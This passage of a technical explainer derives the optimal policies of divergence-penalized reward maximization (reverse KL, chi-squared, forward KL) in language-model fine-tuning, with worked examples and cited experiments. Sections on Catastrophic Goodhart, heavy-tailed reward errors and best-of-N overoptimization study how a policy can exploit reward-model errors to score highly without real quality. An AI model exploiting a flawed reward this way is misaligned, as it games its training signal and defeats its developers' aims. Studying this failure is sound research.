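With G(s) = g(s)/g(0), the equation becomes G(s + c) = G(s) G(c). A higher reward never lowers a weight, so G is nondecreasing. The only nondecreasing solutions are G(s) = exp(ks) with k ≥ 0. If k were zero, the policy would not depend on the rewards, so k is positive.

To find f, take one response with any positive weight w and reward r, and another with weight 1 and reward λ. For every w, some choice of rewards and reference probabilities produces such a pair. The ratio of their weights is w = exp(k(r − λ)/β), and the stationarity condition requires f′(w) = (r − λ)/β, so f′(w) = (log w)/k. The scaling f″(1) = 1 then gives k = 1, so f′(w) = log w and f is the reverse KL generator.

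Statisticians face the same choice when they build families of distributions from a "deformed" exponential, an increasing function that replaces exp. *A class of non-parametric deformed exponential statistical models* (2017) notes that normalizing with a factor outside the function or a shift inside it gives the same result for the ordinary exponential but not for deformed ones. In this literature, Z is the divisive normalization factor and log Z the subtractive one, as *Divergences induced by dual subtractive and divisive normalizations of exponential families* (2023) explains. The power weights of the alpha-divergences approach the exponential as α tends to 1, but the shift can be replaced by a divisor only in the limit.

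### The odds between two responses

Dividing the optimal probabilities of two responses cancels Z:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

The odds between two responses depend on their reference probabilities and the difference in their rewards, but not on any other response. In the example, the reference odds of C against B are 1 to 3, and a reward difference of 1 multiplies them by e, to 0.906. If A's reward rises from 0 to 1, B and C both lose probability, but their odds stay at 0.906. Under chi-squared, the same change raises λ, which shrinks the weights of B and C by different proportions and moves their odds from 0.556 to 0.704. Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model, uses the fact that Z cancels.

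The formula also gives the β at which a rare response with a high reward becomes as likely as a common one with a lower reward. For C and B, this happens when β log 3 = 1, or β ≈ 0.91, and C is more likely than B below this value. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula in a small simulation with two good regions, whose rewards were 0.75 and 1. It predicted a switch at β ≈ 0.132, and the optimized policy switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

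If two responses have equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps their odds the same as under the reference policy, however small β is. For example, on a mathematics problem where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer 0, if the reference policy gives one correct solution fifteen times as often as another, so does the optimal policy. By the general rule, the same holds for every f with a weight function, since equal rewards produce equal weights.

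GX-Chen and colleagues use the odds formula to design a reward that removes the imbalance. They set a reward threshold for good responses and choose the most probable good response in a batch as the anchor. Every other good response y then receives the anchor's reward plus β log(π_ref(anchor)/π_ref(y)). With a threshold of 1 and β = 1, B is the anchor and C's reward becomes 1 + log 3 ≈ 2.10. The optimal policy then gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.269, 0.366 and 0.366. B and C are equally likely even though C's original reward was higher. In their experiments on language models and models that generate molecules, this change improved both quality and diversity.

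### How large the weights become

Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest reward. Since λ lies between these two rewards, every weight is between exp(−R/β) and exp(R/β). A weight also cannot exceed 1/π_ref(y), because no probability exceeds 1. The upper limit exp(R/β) therefore matters most for responses the reference policy almost never gives.

Suppose again that the reference policy gives C with probability one in a million. Under the optimal policy, C's probability is 0.0005% at β = 1 and 6.2% at β = 0.1, and halving β from there to 0.05 raises it to 99.9%.

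Errors in the reward grow in the same way. If the reward model overrates a response by 0.5, its odds against every other response rise by a factor of e^0.5 ≈ 1.6 at β = 1, but by e^5 ≈ 148 at β = 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by e^100, or more than 10⁴³.

Huang and colleagues argue against relying on KL alone partly because of this growth. Adding a chi-squared term to the penalty reduces the largest weight to the order of 1 + R/β. For R = 2 and β = 0.1, that is about 21, compared with e^20 ≈ 485 million under KL alone. A larger β also limits the weights under reverse KL, but it makes the policy respond less to genuine differences in reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly objects that maximizing expected reward itself pushes the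 policy towards a single outcome. The KL penalty opposes this push but doesn't remove it, so β needs careful tuning.

### When Z is infinite

With infinitely many responses and no upper limit on the reward, Z may be infinite. Whether it is depends on how fast the reference policy's probability of a reward above x falls as x grows.

| Reward under the reference policy | Z | Optimal objective |
|---|---|---|
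| Normal, mean μ and variance σ² | finite for every β | μ + σ²/(2β) |
| Exponential, mean 1 | finite only for β > 1 | β log(β/(β − 1)) |
| Heavy-tailed | infinite for every β | none |

A heavy tail falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that for every t > 0, exp(tx) times the probability of a reward above x goes to infinity as x grows. With t = 1/β, Z is at least as large as this product for every x, so Z is infinite.

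If Z is infinite, the objective has no upper bound. Capping all rewards at n replaces Z with a finite value Z_n, and the optimal policy for the capped rewards achieves an objective value of β log Z_n. That policy does at least as well with the uncapped rewards, and β log Z_n grows without limit as n increases.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a stronger result for heavy tails, which is that some policies have both an arbitrarily high mean reward and an arbitrarily small KL from the reference policy. Suppose, for example, that the reference policy's reward exceeds x with probability 1/x² for x ≥ 1, so its mean reward is 2. A new policy follows the reference policy except that, with probability 0.001, it draws from the reference policy's responses with rewards above 10,000. Its mean reward is about 22 and its KL about 0.0105. Raising the threshold to a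 million and lowering the probability to 0.00001 keeps the mean at about 22 but reduces the KL to 0.00015. Extreme rewards are common enough under a heavy tail that a policy can favor them with almost no KL penalty.

The extreme rewards may be errors. If the error in the reward has a heavy tail and true quality does not, a policy can have a very large measured reward and be no better than the reference policy. If both have light tails and are independent, true quality rises without limit as β falls to zero, provided that quality has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence probably fails in practice.

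They also looked for heavy tails in real reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were approximately normally distributed, though the distribution of its scores for random strings of tokens was harder to classify. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found none that would let a policy raise its mean reward much without a large KL divergence. Producing the best such sequence 1% of the time would raise the mean reward by less than 0.03 at a KL divergence of 13.35. These results are reassuring about the reward models of 2024, but they don't show whether later ones will have heavy tails.

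For a language model with a length limit, Z is always finite. But if the reward looks heavy-tailed over its available range, Z can still be very large, and the optimal policy can concentrate on a few responses with extremely high rewards.

### From statistical physics to the default penalty

The identity behind β log Z is much older than reinforcement learning. *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) traces it to Gibbs's work on statistical physics, with rigorous versions by Kullback and Sanov.

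*Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010) was an influential early use of exponential weights in reinforcement learning. Its method sets an upper limit ε on the KL (also called relative entropy) from the observed behaviour, instead of subtracting a penalty. The solution multiplies the observed probabilities by an exponential of the reward, adjusted for the estimated value of the current and next states. The method finds the corresponding penalty strength β by minimizing βε + β log Z. In the running example, a limit of ε = 0.297 gives β = 1.

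Lambert reports that researchers applied a KL penalty to dialogue systems well before large language models became popular, and that it soon became a core technique for fine-tuning pretrained models. In the November 2026 version of the book, Lambert describes a KL penalty towards a reference model as the most popular form of regularization, "used in most RLHF implementations as of 2026".

Training programs do not always optimize the objective they name, however. They have to estimate the KL from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two common estimators, each of which has the correct average:

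- K1 is log(π/π_ref) for the sampled tokens. If the program subtracts it from the reward, the average gradient is correct. If the program adds it to the loss and differentiates it directly, the average gradient is zero, so there is effectively no penalty.
- K3 is π_ref/π − 1 + log(π/π_ref). The popular algorithm GRPO adds it to the loss. The gradient is then that of forward KL for each token, as *EMA Policy Gradient* also notes.

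With one-token responses, the GRPO version would therefore lead to the forward KL optimum instead of the exponential one. Shah and colleagues trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Subtracting K1 from the reward gave stable training and better results on both mathematics and other subjects. Training was also stable with K3 in the loss, but it collapsed with K3 in the reward.

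For reasoning models with very long outputs, *EMA Policy Gradient* instead recommends a separate penalty for each token, because a penalty on the whole response also penalizes each token for the divergence of all later ones. Separate penalties may work better in training, but the exponential formula for whole responses describes the optimum only under the whole-response penalty.

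## Chi-squared and clipped linear weights

For the chi-squared generator ½(t − 1)², the general solution gives the clipped linear weight

w(y) = max(0, 1 + (r(y) − λ)/β).

Each extra unit of reward adds 1/β to a positive weight, if λ stays the same. Under reverse KL it multiplies the weight by exp(1/β).

With the threshold τ = λ − β, the same formula becomes

w(y) = max(0, r(y) − τ)/β.

A response has positive probability only if its reward is above τ, and its weight is then proportional to how far the reward exceeds τ. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) use this form in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* but write λ for the threshold τ, so their λ equals the λ here minus β.

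Latham and Moharrami omit the factor of 1/2 from the divergence, so their formula is max(0, 1 + (r − λ)/(2β)), with 2β in place of β.

### Mean and variance

Let r̄ be the mean reward under the reference policy. If no weight needs clipping, the average weight is 1 + (r̄ − λ)/β. It must equal 1, so λ = r̄ and

w(y) = 1 + (r(y) − r̄)/β.

The new mean reward is the reference average of w·r, which works out as

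r̄ + Var(r)/β,

where Var(r) is the variance of the reward under the reference policy. The divergence is Var(r)/(2β²), so the penalty is exactly half the gain in reward and the optimal objective is r̄ + Var(r)/(2β). In the running example, the variance is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 − 0.5² = 0.45. With β = 1, the mean reward therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.95, and the penalty is 0.225.

The gain of any policy is the covariance of its weights with the rewards, and the variance of the weights is 2D, where D is the chi-squared divergence. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gain is therefore at most √(2D·Var(r)). The trial policy from the first section has D = 0.525, so its gain can be at most 0.687, and its actual gain is 0.6.

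The lowest weight is 1 − (r̄ − r_min)/β, where r_min is the lowest reward. Clipping starts when β falls below r̄ − r_min, because this weight becomes negative. In the example, this threshold is β = 0.5, where the probability of A reaches zero.

### Finding the responses that survive

Whether a response keeps any probability depends on how much better the reference policy's other responses are. Response y has positive probability exactly when

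Σ_z π_ref(z) max(0, r(z) − r(y)) < β.

The left-hand side is the expected improvement over y from one draw of the reference policy, counting worse draws as zero. Dividing it by β gives the total probability the formula would assign if the threshold were r(y). If that total is less than 1, the true threshold is lower than r(y), so y gets positive probability.

The expected improvement is 0.5 over A, 0.1 over B and 0 over C. As β decreases, A therefore drops out at β = 0.5 and B at β = 0.1, while C always stays. Responses with lower rewards drop out first, and responses with equal rewards drop out at the same β, however common or rare they are.

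An exact algorithm for λ follows from the same idea:

1. Sort the responses by reward and start with all of them.
2. For the remaining responses, let P be their total reference probability and T the sum of π_ref·r. Solve (T − τP)/β = 1, which gives τ = (T − β)/P.
3. If the lowest remaining reward is above τ, stop and set λ = τ + β. Otherwise remove the responses with that reward and repeat step 2.

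Removing a response whose reward is at or below τ never lowers τ, so the algorithm never has to restore a response. It stops at the latest when only the highest-reward responses remain, because τ is then r_max − β/P, which is below r_max. Huang and colleagues prove that the method is exact and takes time proportional to N log N for N responses, most of it spent on sorting.

| β | Remaining | T | P | τ | Next step |
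|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | stop |
| 0.4 | A, B, C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | remove A |
| 0.4 | B, C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | stop |
| 0.1 | A, B, C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | remove A |
| 0.1 | B, C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | remove B |
| 0.1 | C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | stop |

The resulting policies are:

| β | λ | A | B | C | Mean reward | Divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.950 | 0.225 | 0.725 |
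| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.400 | 0.900 | 0.950 |
| 0.4 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.5625 | 0.4375 | 1.438 | 0.984 | 1.044 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.000 | 4.500 | 1.550 |

Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the mean reward by less than 0.04, because A's probability is already zero and further gains can come only from moving probability from B to C. In general, the clipped solution is the unclipped solution to a smaller problem. The smaller problem's reference policy is the original one restricted to the surviving responses, and its penalty strength is β/P. For β = 0.4, the restricted reference policy gives B and C probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, with a mean reward of 1.25 and a variance of 0.1875. Since P = 0.4, the penalty strength is 0.4/0.4 = 1, and the clipped solution's mean reward is 1.25 + 0.1875/1 = 1.4375.

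When a single response has the highest reward, it gets all the probability once β is at most its reference probability times the gap between its reward and the second-highest reward. For C, this threshold is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Lowering β below the threshold does not change the policy.

Martins and Astudillo (2016) had already proposed the same calculation in *From Softmax to Sparsemax* as a replacement for softmax, the usual way of turning a network's scores into probabilities. Sparsemax returns the probability vector closest to the scores in Euclidean distance. This vector often contains exact zeros, whereas softmax makes every probability positive. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) writes the result as max(0, z − τ) for scores z, where τ is chosen so that the probabilities sum to one.

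If all K responses have the same reference probability, the chi-squared policy is the sparsemax of r/(βK), which is the Euclidean projection of that vector onto the probability simplex. If the reference probabilities differ, the policy is a projection under a weighted distance that divides each squared difference by the reference probability. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes that a method similar to finding a median computes the Euclidean projection in linear expected time, without sorting.

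### Formulas that leave out the clipping

Some published tables omit the maximum from the weight. *GeMPO* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) states the clipped solution in a proposition, but its table of weights lists a plain power for the alpha-divergences, which include chi-squared. For chi-squared, that power is the unclipped linear weight.

The unclipped formula is exact when β is at least r̄ − r_min. This condition is hard to meet for a language model, because the possible responses include nonsense with very low rewards. The formula may still be a good approximation if such responses are rare. If the rewards are normally distributed under the reference policy, some clipping occurs at every β. Clipping gives zero weight to responses that make up about 0.1% of the reference probability when β is three standard deviations of the reward, 18% when β is one standard deviation, and 43% when β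 is half a standard deviation.

When clipping matters, setting the negative unclipped weights to zero and rescaling the rest does not generally give the optimal policy. In the example with β = 0.1, the unclipped formula gives A, B and C the values −2.4, 1.8 and 1.6. Clipping and rescaling gives 0, 0.53 and 0.47, with an objective of 1.36, while the optimum is 1.55. The threshold has to change when responses drop out, so the algorithm recomputes it after every removal.

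A fixed threshold can also be optimal for a different β. QVPO, an earlier method for training control policies, gives each action the weight max(0, Q − V), where Q is the action's value and V is the average value in that state. In the notation here, this sets τ = r̄. After rescaling, the policy is the chi-squared optimum for β equal to the average of max(0, r − r̄), so the effective penalty strength depends on the spread of the values in each state. In the running example this β is 0.3, and the policy is 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Ma and colleagues instead interpret QVPO's weighting as a chi-squared penalty with a fixed strength.

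### How large a weight can become

At λ = r̄ the unclipped weights average 1, and clipping can only raise that average. The correct λ is therefore at least r̄, and every weight is at most

1 + (r_max − r̄)/β ≤ 1 + R/β,

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest reward. The bound grows linearly as β falls, whereas the corresponding bound for reverse KL is exp(R/β).

The difference is largest for rare responses. In the earlier example, the reference policy gives C a probability of one in a million. The chi-squared policy at β = 0.05 gives C a weight of 23 and so a probability of 0.0023%, compared with 99.9% under reverse KL.

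Reward errors also have a limited effect, since overrating one response by δ raises its weight by at most δ/β, because the error cannot lower λ. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.5 adds at most 5 to the weight, so the probability of a response with a reference probability of one in a million rises by at most five in a million.

The bound that protects against rare responses with inflated rewards also limits the probability of rare responses with accurate rewards. If C really is the best response, the chi-squared policy almost never gives it until β is close to one in a million.

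### Zero probability in practice

A language model can only approach the exact zeros of the clipped solution. Its last step is a softmax over tokens, so every token, and therefore every response of finite length, has positive probability. Training can make that probability very small, but making it zero would require an infinite difference between token scores.

A policy that assigns a response zero probability never produces it, so mistakes about that response can go uncorrected. Suppose A's true reward is 3 but the reward model mistakenly gives it 0. With β = 0.4, the optimal policy never produces A, so people who judge the policy's responses never see A and can't correct the error. If developers then use this policy as the reference for another round, A's probability stays at zero, because the new policy multiplies each reference probability by a weight. One remedy is to keep sampling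 some responses from the original reference policy.

Clipping also discards information. Once A's probability is zero, lowering its reward further does not change the policy, so we can infer from the policy only that A's reward is at most τ. This complicates recovering rewards from policies, which a later section covers.

Latham and Moharrami point out a related difficulty in their problem with two rewards, where an algorithm searches for the multiplier on the second reward. With clipping, the policy can stay the same over a range of multipliers. The function the algorithm minimizes is then a straight line over that range, and their guarantee of strong convexity under KL does not automatically carry over.

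### Signed weights

Ma and colleagues handle low-reward actions differently, by dropping the requirement that probabilities be non-negative. For chi-squared, the optimum is then the unclipped line at every β. In the example with β = 0.4, this line assigns weights of −0.15, 0.675 and 0.475, which sum to one.

The "mean reward" of this signed target is 1.625, and the gain is again Var(r)/β. More generally, the target never has a lower mean reward than the current policy if the weights increase with reward and the target sums to one, because the gain is the covariance between the reward and an increasing function of it. However, this theorem is about the signed target, and an actual policy can't give an action a negative probability.

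The method trains diffusion policies, which turn random noise into an action step by step. Training draws actions from the current policy and weights the prediction error on each one. A positive weight pulls the policy towards an action, and a negative weight pushes it away. If negative weights dominate in some region, the loss is unbounded below there and training can become unstable. The practical version therefore replaces zero in the clipping formula with a small negative limit ℓ.

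In one test, the reward had two peaks and the policy started near the lower one. With clipped linear weights, the policy got stuck there in every run, but with ℓ = −0.3 it escaped. Setting ℓ to −0.3 or −0.5 worked best, and larger negative weights made training unstable.

The largest improvement came from fine-tuning a generator of DNA sequences to increase predicted gene activity:

| Weights | Predicted activity |
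|---|---|
| Exponential (best earlier method) | 6.52 |
| Clipped linear | 6.54 |
| Signed, ℓ = −0.1 | 6.95 |
| Signed, ℓ = −0.3 | 7.45 |
| Signed, ℓ = −0.5 | 5.62 |

The last result also varied far more than the others. Small negative limits brought only marginal gains on two of the simulated locomotion tasks. Without negative weights, the clipped linear method averaged 113% of a standard algorithm's score across the locomotion tasks, slightly below the exponential method's 117%. The DNA scores come from a learned model, so a laboratory test might show a smaller difference.

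wd1, an earlier method for diffusion language models, also uses negative weights and scored only 3.78 on the DNA task. Ma and colleagues present it as an example of their framework, but its weights sum to zero over each group of responses. Their improvement theorem requires a total of one, so it doesn't cover wd1.

### Sampling from the optimal policy without training

The bound on the weights makes it practical to sample from the chi-squared policy with no training at all. Huang and colleagues call their method inference-time pessimism. It needs only responses from the reference policy and their rewards:

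1. Draw N responses and use the sorting algorithm to find the threshold τ at which the sample average of max(0, r − τ)/β is 1.
2. Set M = (R_max − τ)/β, where R_max is an upper limit on the reward. No weight exceeds M.
3. Draw further responses one at a time and accept each with probability w/M. Return the first accepted response. If N draws bring no acceptance, return one more draw from the reference policy.

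This is rejection sampling. The chance of drawing y and then accepting it is π_ref(y)·w(y)/M, which is proportional to the optimal probability. In the example with β = 0.4 and the exact threshold of 0.25, M is 4.375. The method always rejects A, accepts B with probability 3/7 and always accepts C. Accepted responses are B 56.25% of the time and C 43.75% of the time, which matches the optimal policy.

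With the chi-squared penalty, rejection sampling needs M draws on average to get one acceptance, where M is at most of order 1 + R_max/β. The number of draws can grow exponentially in R_max/β for reverse KL.

The usual alternative is best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward. With a larger N, the draws are more likely to include better responses, but also responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose C's true reward is 0 instead of 2, as in the first section. The true mean reward of best-of-N is 0.30 for N = 1, rises to 0.53 for N = 4, and falls to 0.34 for N = 10 and almost zero for N = 100. The chi-squared policy with β = 0.4 has a true mean reward of 0.56, and a larger N only makes sampling from it more accurate. The choice of β still matters, because at β = 0.1 the policy always gives C and its true mean reward is zero.

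#### The guarantee

Let ε² be the average squared error of the reward model under the reference policy. The average error under any policy π equals the average, under the reference policy, of the weight w times the error. By Cauchy–Schwarz, this is at most ε√C, where C is the average of w² under the reference policy, which equals 1 + 2D. Huang and colleagues call C the coverage coefficient. A chi-squared penalty therefore controls the harm reward errors can do, which is why they describe the method as pessimistic.

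The bound can be exact. If C's true reward is 0, then ε² = 0.1 × 2² = 0.4. The policy that always answers C has a coverage coefficient of 10, so the bound is √(0.4 × 10) = 2, which is how much the reward model overestimates that policy's reward.

Now compare the method's true mean reward with that of any other policy, whose coverage coefficient is C*. Up to constant factors, the method falls short by at most

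ε√C* + βC* + ε²/β,

provided N is at least of the order of R_max/β, times a logarithm. With β = ε/√C*, all three terms equal ε√C*. For any algorithm, however much computation it uses, there are problems in which the shortfall is at least a quarter of this amount. The method is therefore optimal up to constants in the worst case. In practice C* and ε are unknown, so β needs tuning.

Best-of-N has a weaker guarantee than the chi-squared method. When C* is bounded, its worst-case shortfall is of order ε^(2/3) even with the best N, ignoring logarithms. For ε = 0.001 this is 0.01, compared with 0.001 for the chi-squared method. Best-of-N matches the chi-squared method's rate if the comparison policy's largest weight, and not just its average weight, is small. It also needs fewer samples, of order ε^(−2/3) instead of 1/ε.

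#### The experiments

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics and chemistry questions with several language models and four reward models. They generated about 20,000 responses per question and repeatedly drew subsets from them. The table shows the percentage improvement in accuracy over the reference policy for Mistral-7B with N = 8,192. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH contains harder ones.

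| Reward model | GSM8K, chi-squared | GSM8K, best-of-N | MATH, chi-squared | MATH, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 4.2 | −12.1 | 10.3 | −20.1 |
| GEMMA-RM | 25.4 | 22.5 | 46.2 | 47.5 |
| LLAMA-RM | 57.3 | 58.3 | 129.6 | 133.1 |
| ARMO-RM | 53.2 | 63.7 | 91.4 | 102.1 |

With the weakest reward model, OASST, best-of-N gave worse answers than the reference policy, but the chi-squared method did not. With ARMO-RM, best-of-N did clearly better than the chi-squared method on GSM8K. On one problem the researchers examined closely, ARMO-RM gave its highest scores only to correct answers, so choosing the highest-scoring answer was safe and pessimism had little benefit.

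The comparison favours the chi-squared method because the researchers chose its best β but kept N fixed for best-of-N. With a well-chosen N, the two methods performed similarly. Huang and colleagues attribute the similarity to the tasks, where every answer is either right or wrong. The ideal policy then gives all correct answers the same weight, so its largest weight equals its average weight and best-of-N has its stronger guarantee. They expect a larger difference on tasks with finer grades of quality, such as judging whole proofs, but did not test this. A small trial on open-ended instructions was too noisy to show a difference between the methods.

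## Forward KL and hyperbolic weights

The forward KL generator, −log t + t − 1, has the derivative 1 − 1/t. Setting this equal to (r − λ)/β and solving for t gives the weight. With Z* = λ + β, it is

w(y) = β/(Z* − r(y)).

The weight is a hyperbolic function of the reward, with a pole at Z*. Every weight must be positive and finite, so Z* must exceed the highest reward. Because the weight is never zero, the optimal policy under forward KL gives positive probability to every response that the reference policy can produce.

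### Finding Z*

For a trial value Z, the probabilities add up to Σ_y π_ref(y) β/(Z − r(y)). With finitely many responses, exactly one Z above r_max makes this total 1, and it lies in the bracket

max_y [r(y) + β π_ref(y)] ≤ Z* ≤ r_max + β.

The lower limit holds because each response's probability, β π_ref(y)/(Z* − r(y)), is at most 1, so Z* ≥ r(y) + β π_ref(y) for every y. At the upper limit, every denominator is at least β, so no weight exceeds 1 and the total is at most 1. A larger Z would lower the total further, so Z* cannot exceed this limit. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) prove these bounds in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* and find Z* by bisection.

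*Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) uses Newton's method instead, which repeatedly moves Z to the point where the curve's tangent at the current Z reaches 1. The total is a convex function of Z, so its tangents lie below it, and a search that starts from the lower limit never passes Z*. In the running example with β = 1, the bracket runs from 2.1 to 3, and the search starts at 2.1 and moves to 2.1538, 2.1950, 2.2076 and 2.2083. From the upper limit, the first step lands at 0.72, below the highest reward, where the formula gives negative weights.

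| β | Z* | A | B | C | Mean reward | Forward KL | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.819 | 0.426 | 0.330 | 0.244 | 0.819 | 0.088 | 0.643 |
| 1 | 2.208 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.480 | 1.208 | 0.375 | 0.833 |
| 0.4 | 2.052 | 0.117 | 0.114 | 0.769 | 1.652 | 1.067 | 1.225 |
| 0.1 | 2.011 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.940 | 1.911 | 2.270 | 1.684 |

### Why B loses probability

B's reward of 1 is twice the reference mean of 0.5, yet at β = 1 its probability falls from 0.3 to 0.248 because its reward is below the optimal policy's mean reward. The weight formula can be written as π(y)(Z* − r(y)) = β π_ref(y). Summing over all responses shows that Z* minus the optimal policy's mean reward equals β, so λ = Z* − β is that mean reward.

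A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds λ, which under forward KL is the average reward of the new policy. At β = 1, C raises that average to 1.208, above B's reward of 1, so B loses probability. B's probability is unchanged at β = 1.4, where the average is exactly 1. Under chi-squared without clipping, λ is the mean reward of the reference policy, so B gains probability.

### How small and how large a weight can be

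Since Z* is at most r_max + β, every weight is at least β/(β + R), where R is again the difference between the highest and lowest reward. For R = 2 and β = 0.1, this lower bound is 1/21, whereas the bound for reverse KL is e^−20, or about two in a billion. As β falls, the probability of an inferior response approaches β π_ref(y)/(r_max − r(y)), so it shrinks only in proportion to β. In the last row of the table, A and B are almost equally likely because A is twice as common as B under the reference policy but twice as far below C in reward.

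There is no comparable bound at the other end. The gap between Z* and the highest reward can be as small as β π_ref(y), which makes the weight 1/π_ref(y), the largest any policy can give y.

The case of two responses has a closed form. Let q be the reference probability of the better response and k the ratio of β to the difference in reward. The optimal probability of the better response is

½ [1 − k + √((1 − k)² + 4kq)].

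If k = 1, this is √q, so a response's probability rises from one in a million under the reference policy to one in a thousand. If k is below 1, the probability is at least 1 − k, however small q is.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, obtained the same expression for GRPO, whose sampled penalty has the gradient of forward KL (which they call reverse KL). They looked for policies that GRPO would leave unchanged, ignoring its clipping of large updates. GRPO scores each response relative to a group drawn for the same prompt and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the size of the reward difference has no effect. For a question with two answers and fixed rewards, k therefore equals β when each group has two responses. The default β in a popular training library was 0.04, which gives the better answer at least 96% of the probability.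 With very large groups, the minimum is 1/(1 + β²), or 99.8% for the same β. They conclude that at such settings the outcome may depend mostly on the reward and very little on the reference policy.

### What "mass-covering" does and does not cover

People often call forward KL "mass-covering" or "mode-covering". *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) defines a mode-covering fit to a distribution with several peaks, or modes, as one that captures all of them. *TMPO* (2026), which presents a method for fine-tuning diffusion models, gives the usual argument that forward KL goes to infinity as the fitted probability of any outcome possible under the target goes to zero.

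In the penalized reward problem, the distribution to cover is the reference policy, which may be largely unrelated to the high-reward responses. The argument holds for the lower end of the weights, where every weight is at least β/(β + R). But an infinite penalty at zero doesn't limit how large a weight can become. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives A and B 3% each and C the other 94%.

More generally, suppose the best response's reward exceeds every other by at least Δ. Because Z* exceeds the highest reward, every other response has a weight below β/Δ, so their total probability is also below β/Δ. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves a similar result for KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties, in which the optimal probability of the best option approaches 1 as Δ/β grows. The options in that result are groups of responses that training reinforces or suppresses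 together, and responses in the same group tend in practice to share a solution method. In the paper's experiments on reasoning problems, accuracy under GRPO eventually collapsed with either penalty and without one.

The contrast with reverse KL is also weaker than the labels suggest. The exponential weights of the reverse KL optimum are never zero, although Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, write that reverse KL may leave zero probability where the reference policy has some. *TMPO* presents a diversity guarantee as an advantage over reverse KL, but derives it from Pinsker's inequality, which holds for KL in either direction. Under that inequality, no probability can differ between two distributions by more than √(KL/2).

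Some evidence suggests that forward KL preserves variety during training. *EMA Policy Gradient* trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine and compared the two penalties, estimating each from the most likely tokens plus one sampled token. Average accuracy over seven datasets was 42.3% with forward KL and 36.4% with reverse KL. For most of training, the forward KL policy's next-token probabilities were also more spread out (higher entropy). However, adding a term that moves probability away from the most likely tokens raised reverse KL's accuracy to 42.5%. The forward KL runs also used half the learning rate. Because β was small (0.001) and the reference policy moved during training, the comparison probably reflects the training process more than the difference between the two optima.

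### Rewards without an upper limit

Forward KL, like any divergence with a finite slope at infinity, has no optimal policy for any β when rewards have no upper limit. Moving a small share of the probability adds only a limited penalty, wherever that share goes. Suppose a policy multiplies every reference probability by 1 − p and gives the remaining share p to any set of responses. No weight falls below 1 − p, so the divergence is at most log(1/(1 − p)). For p = 0.01 and β = 1, the penalty is at most 0.01005.

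If the reference policy's mean reward is near zero, moving 1% of the probability to responses with rewards above 1,000 raises the mean by about 10. If those rewards are above a million, the mean rises by about 10,000. The penalty is at most 0.01005 in both cases.

Even when rewards have thin tails, as with a normal distribution under the reference policy, the forward KL objective has no optimum for any β. The reverse KL objective has one for every β, because only the reverse KL penalty keeps growing as the chosen responses become rarer. For a standard normal reward, moving a share p of the probability to rewards above x adds a reverse KL penalty of roughly βpx²/2, which eventually outgrows the gain in expected reward of about px.

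Limiting response length restores a maximum, but a single response with an inflated reward may then receive a large share of the probability.

### A lump of probability at the best point

With a continuous range of responses, bounded rewards are enough for a finite maximum, but the hyperbolic formula may not account for all of the probability. Suppose the responses are the numbers from 0 to 1, the reward of each is the number itself, and the reference density is 2(1 − r). For a given Z, the formula assigns the total probability

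∫ 2(1 − r) β/(Z − r) dr, with r from 0 to 1.

The total probability is largest at the smallest possible Z, which is 1, where it equals 2β. For β = 0.25 this is only one half. The optimal policy therefore spreads half its probability evenly between 0 and 1 and puts the other half on the best point, r = 1, even though the reference policy has zero density there. Its mean reward is 0.75, compared with one third for the reference policy. Policies that have to spread their probability smoothly can get arbitrarily close to this optimum but never reach it.

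No such lump forms if enough of the reference probability lies near the maximum reward. With a uniform density in this example, the total goes to infinity as Z approaches 1, so the formula has an ordinary solution for every β. If the reward has a smooth, rounded peak where the reference density is positive, an ordinary solution always exists in one or two dimensions. In three or more, a lump can form because much less of the volume lies close to the peak.

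A very rare best response among finitely many can receive a similar lump, as in the Jensen–Shannon example.

### The same policy in game search

AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, was already computing an approximation to this policy before anyone recognized it. For each position, a neural network proposes a probability π_θ(a) for every move a. A tree search then runs many simulated continuations. At a position that it has already visited N times, each simulation chooses the move with the highest value of

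Q(a) + c π_θ(a) √N/(1 + n(a)),

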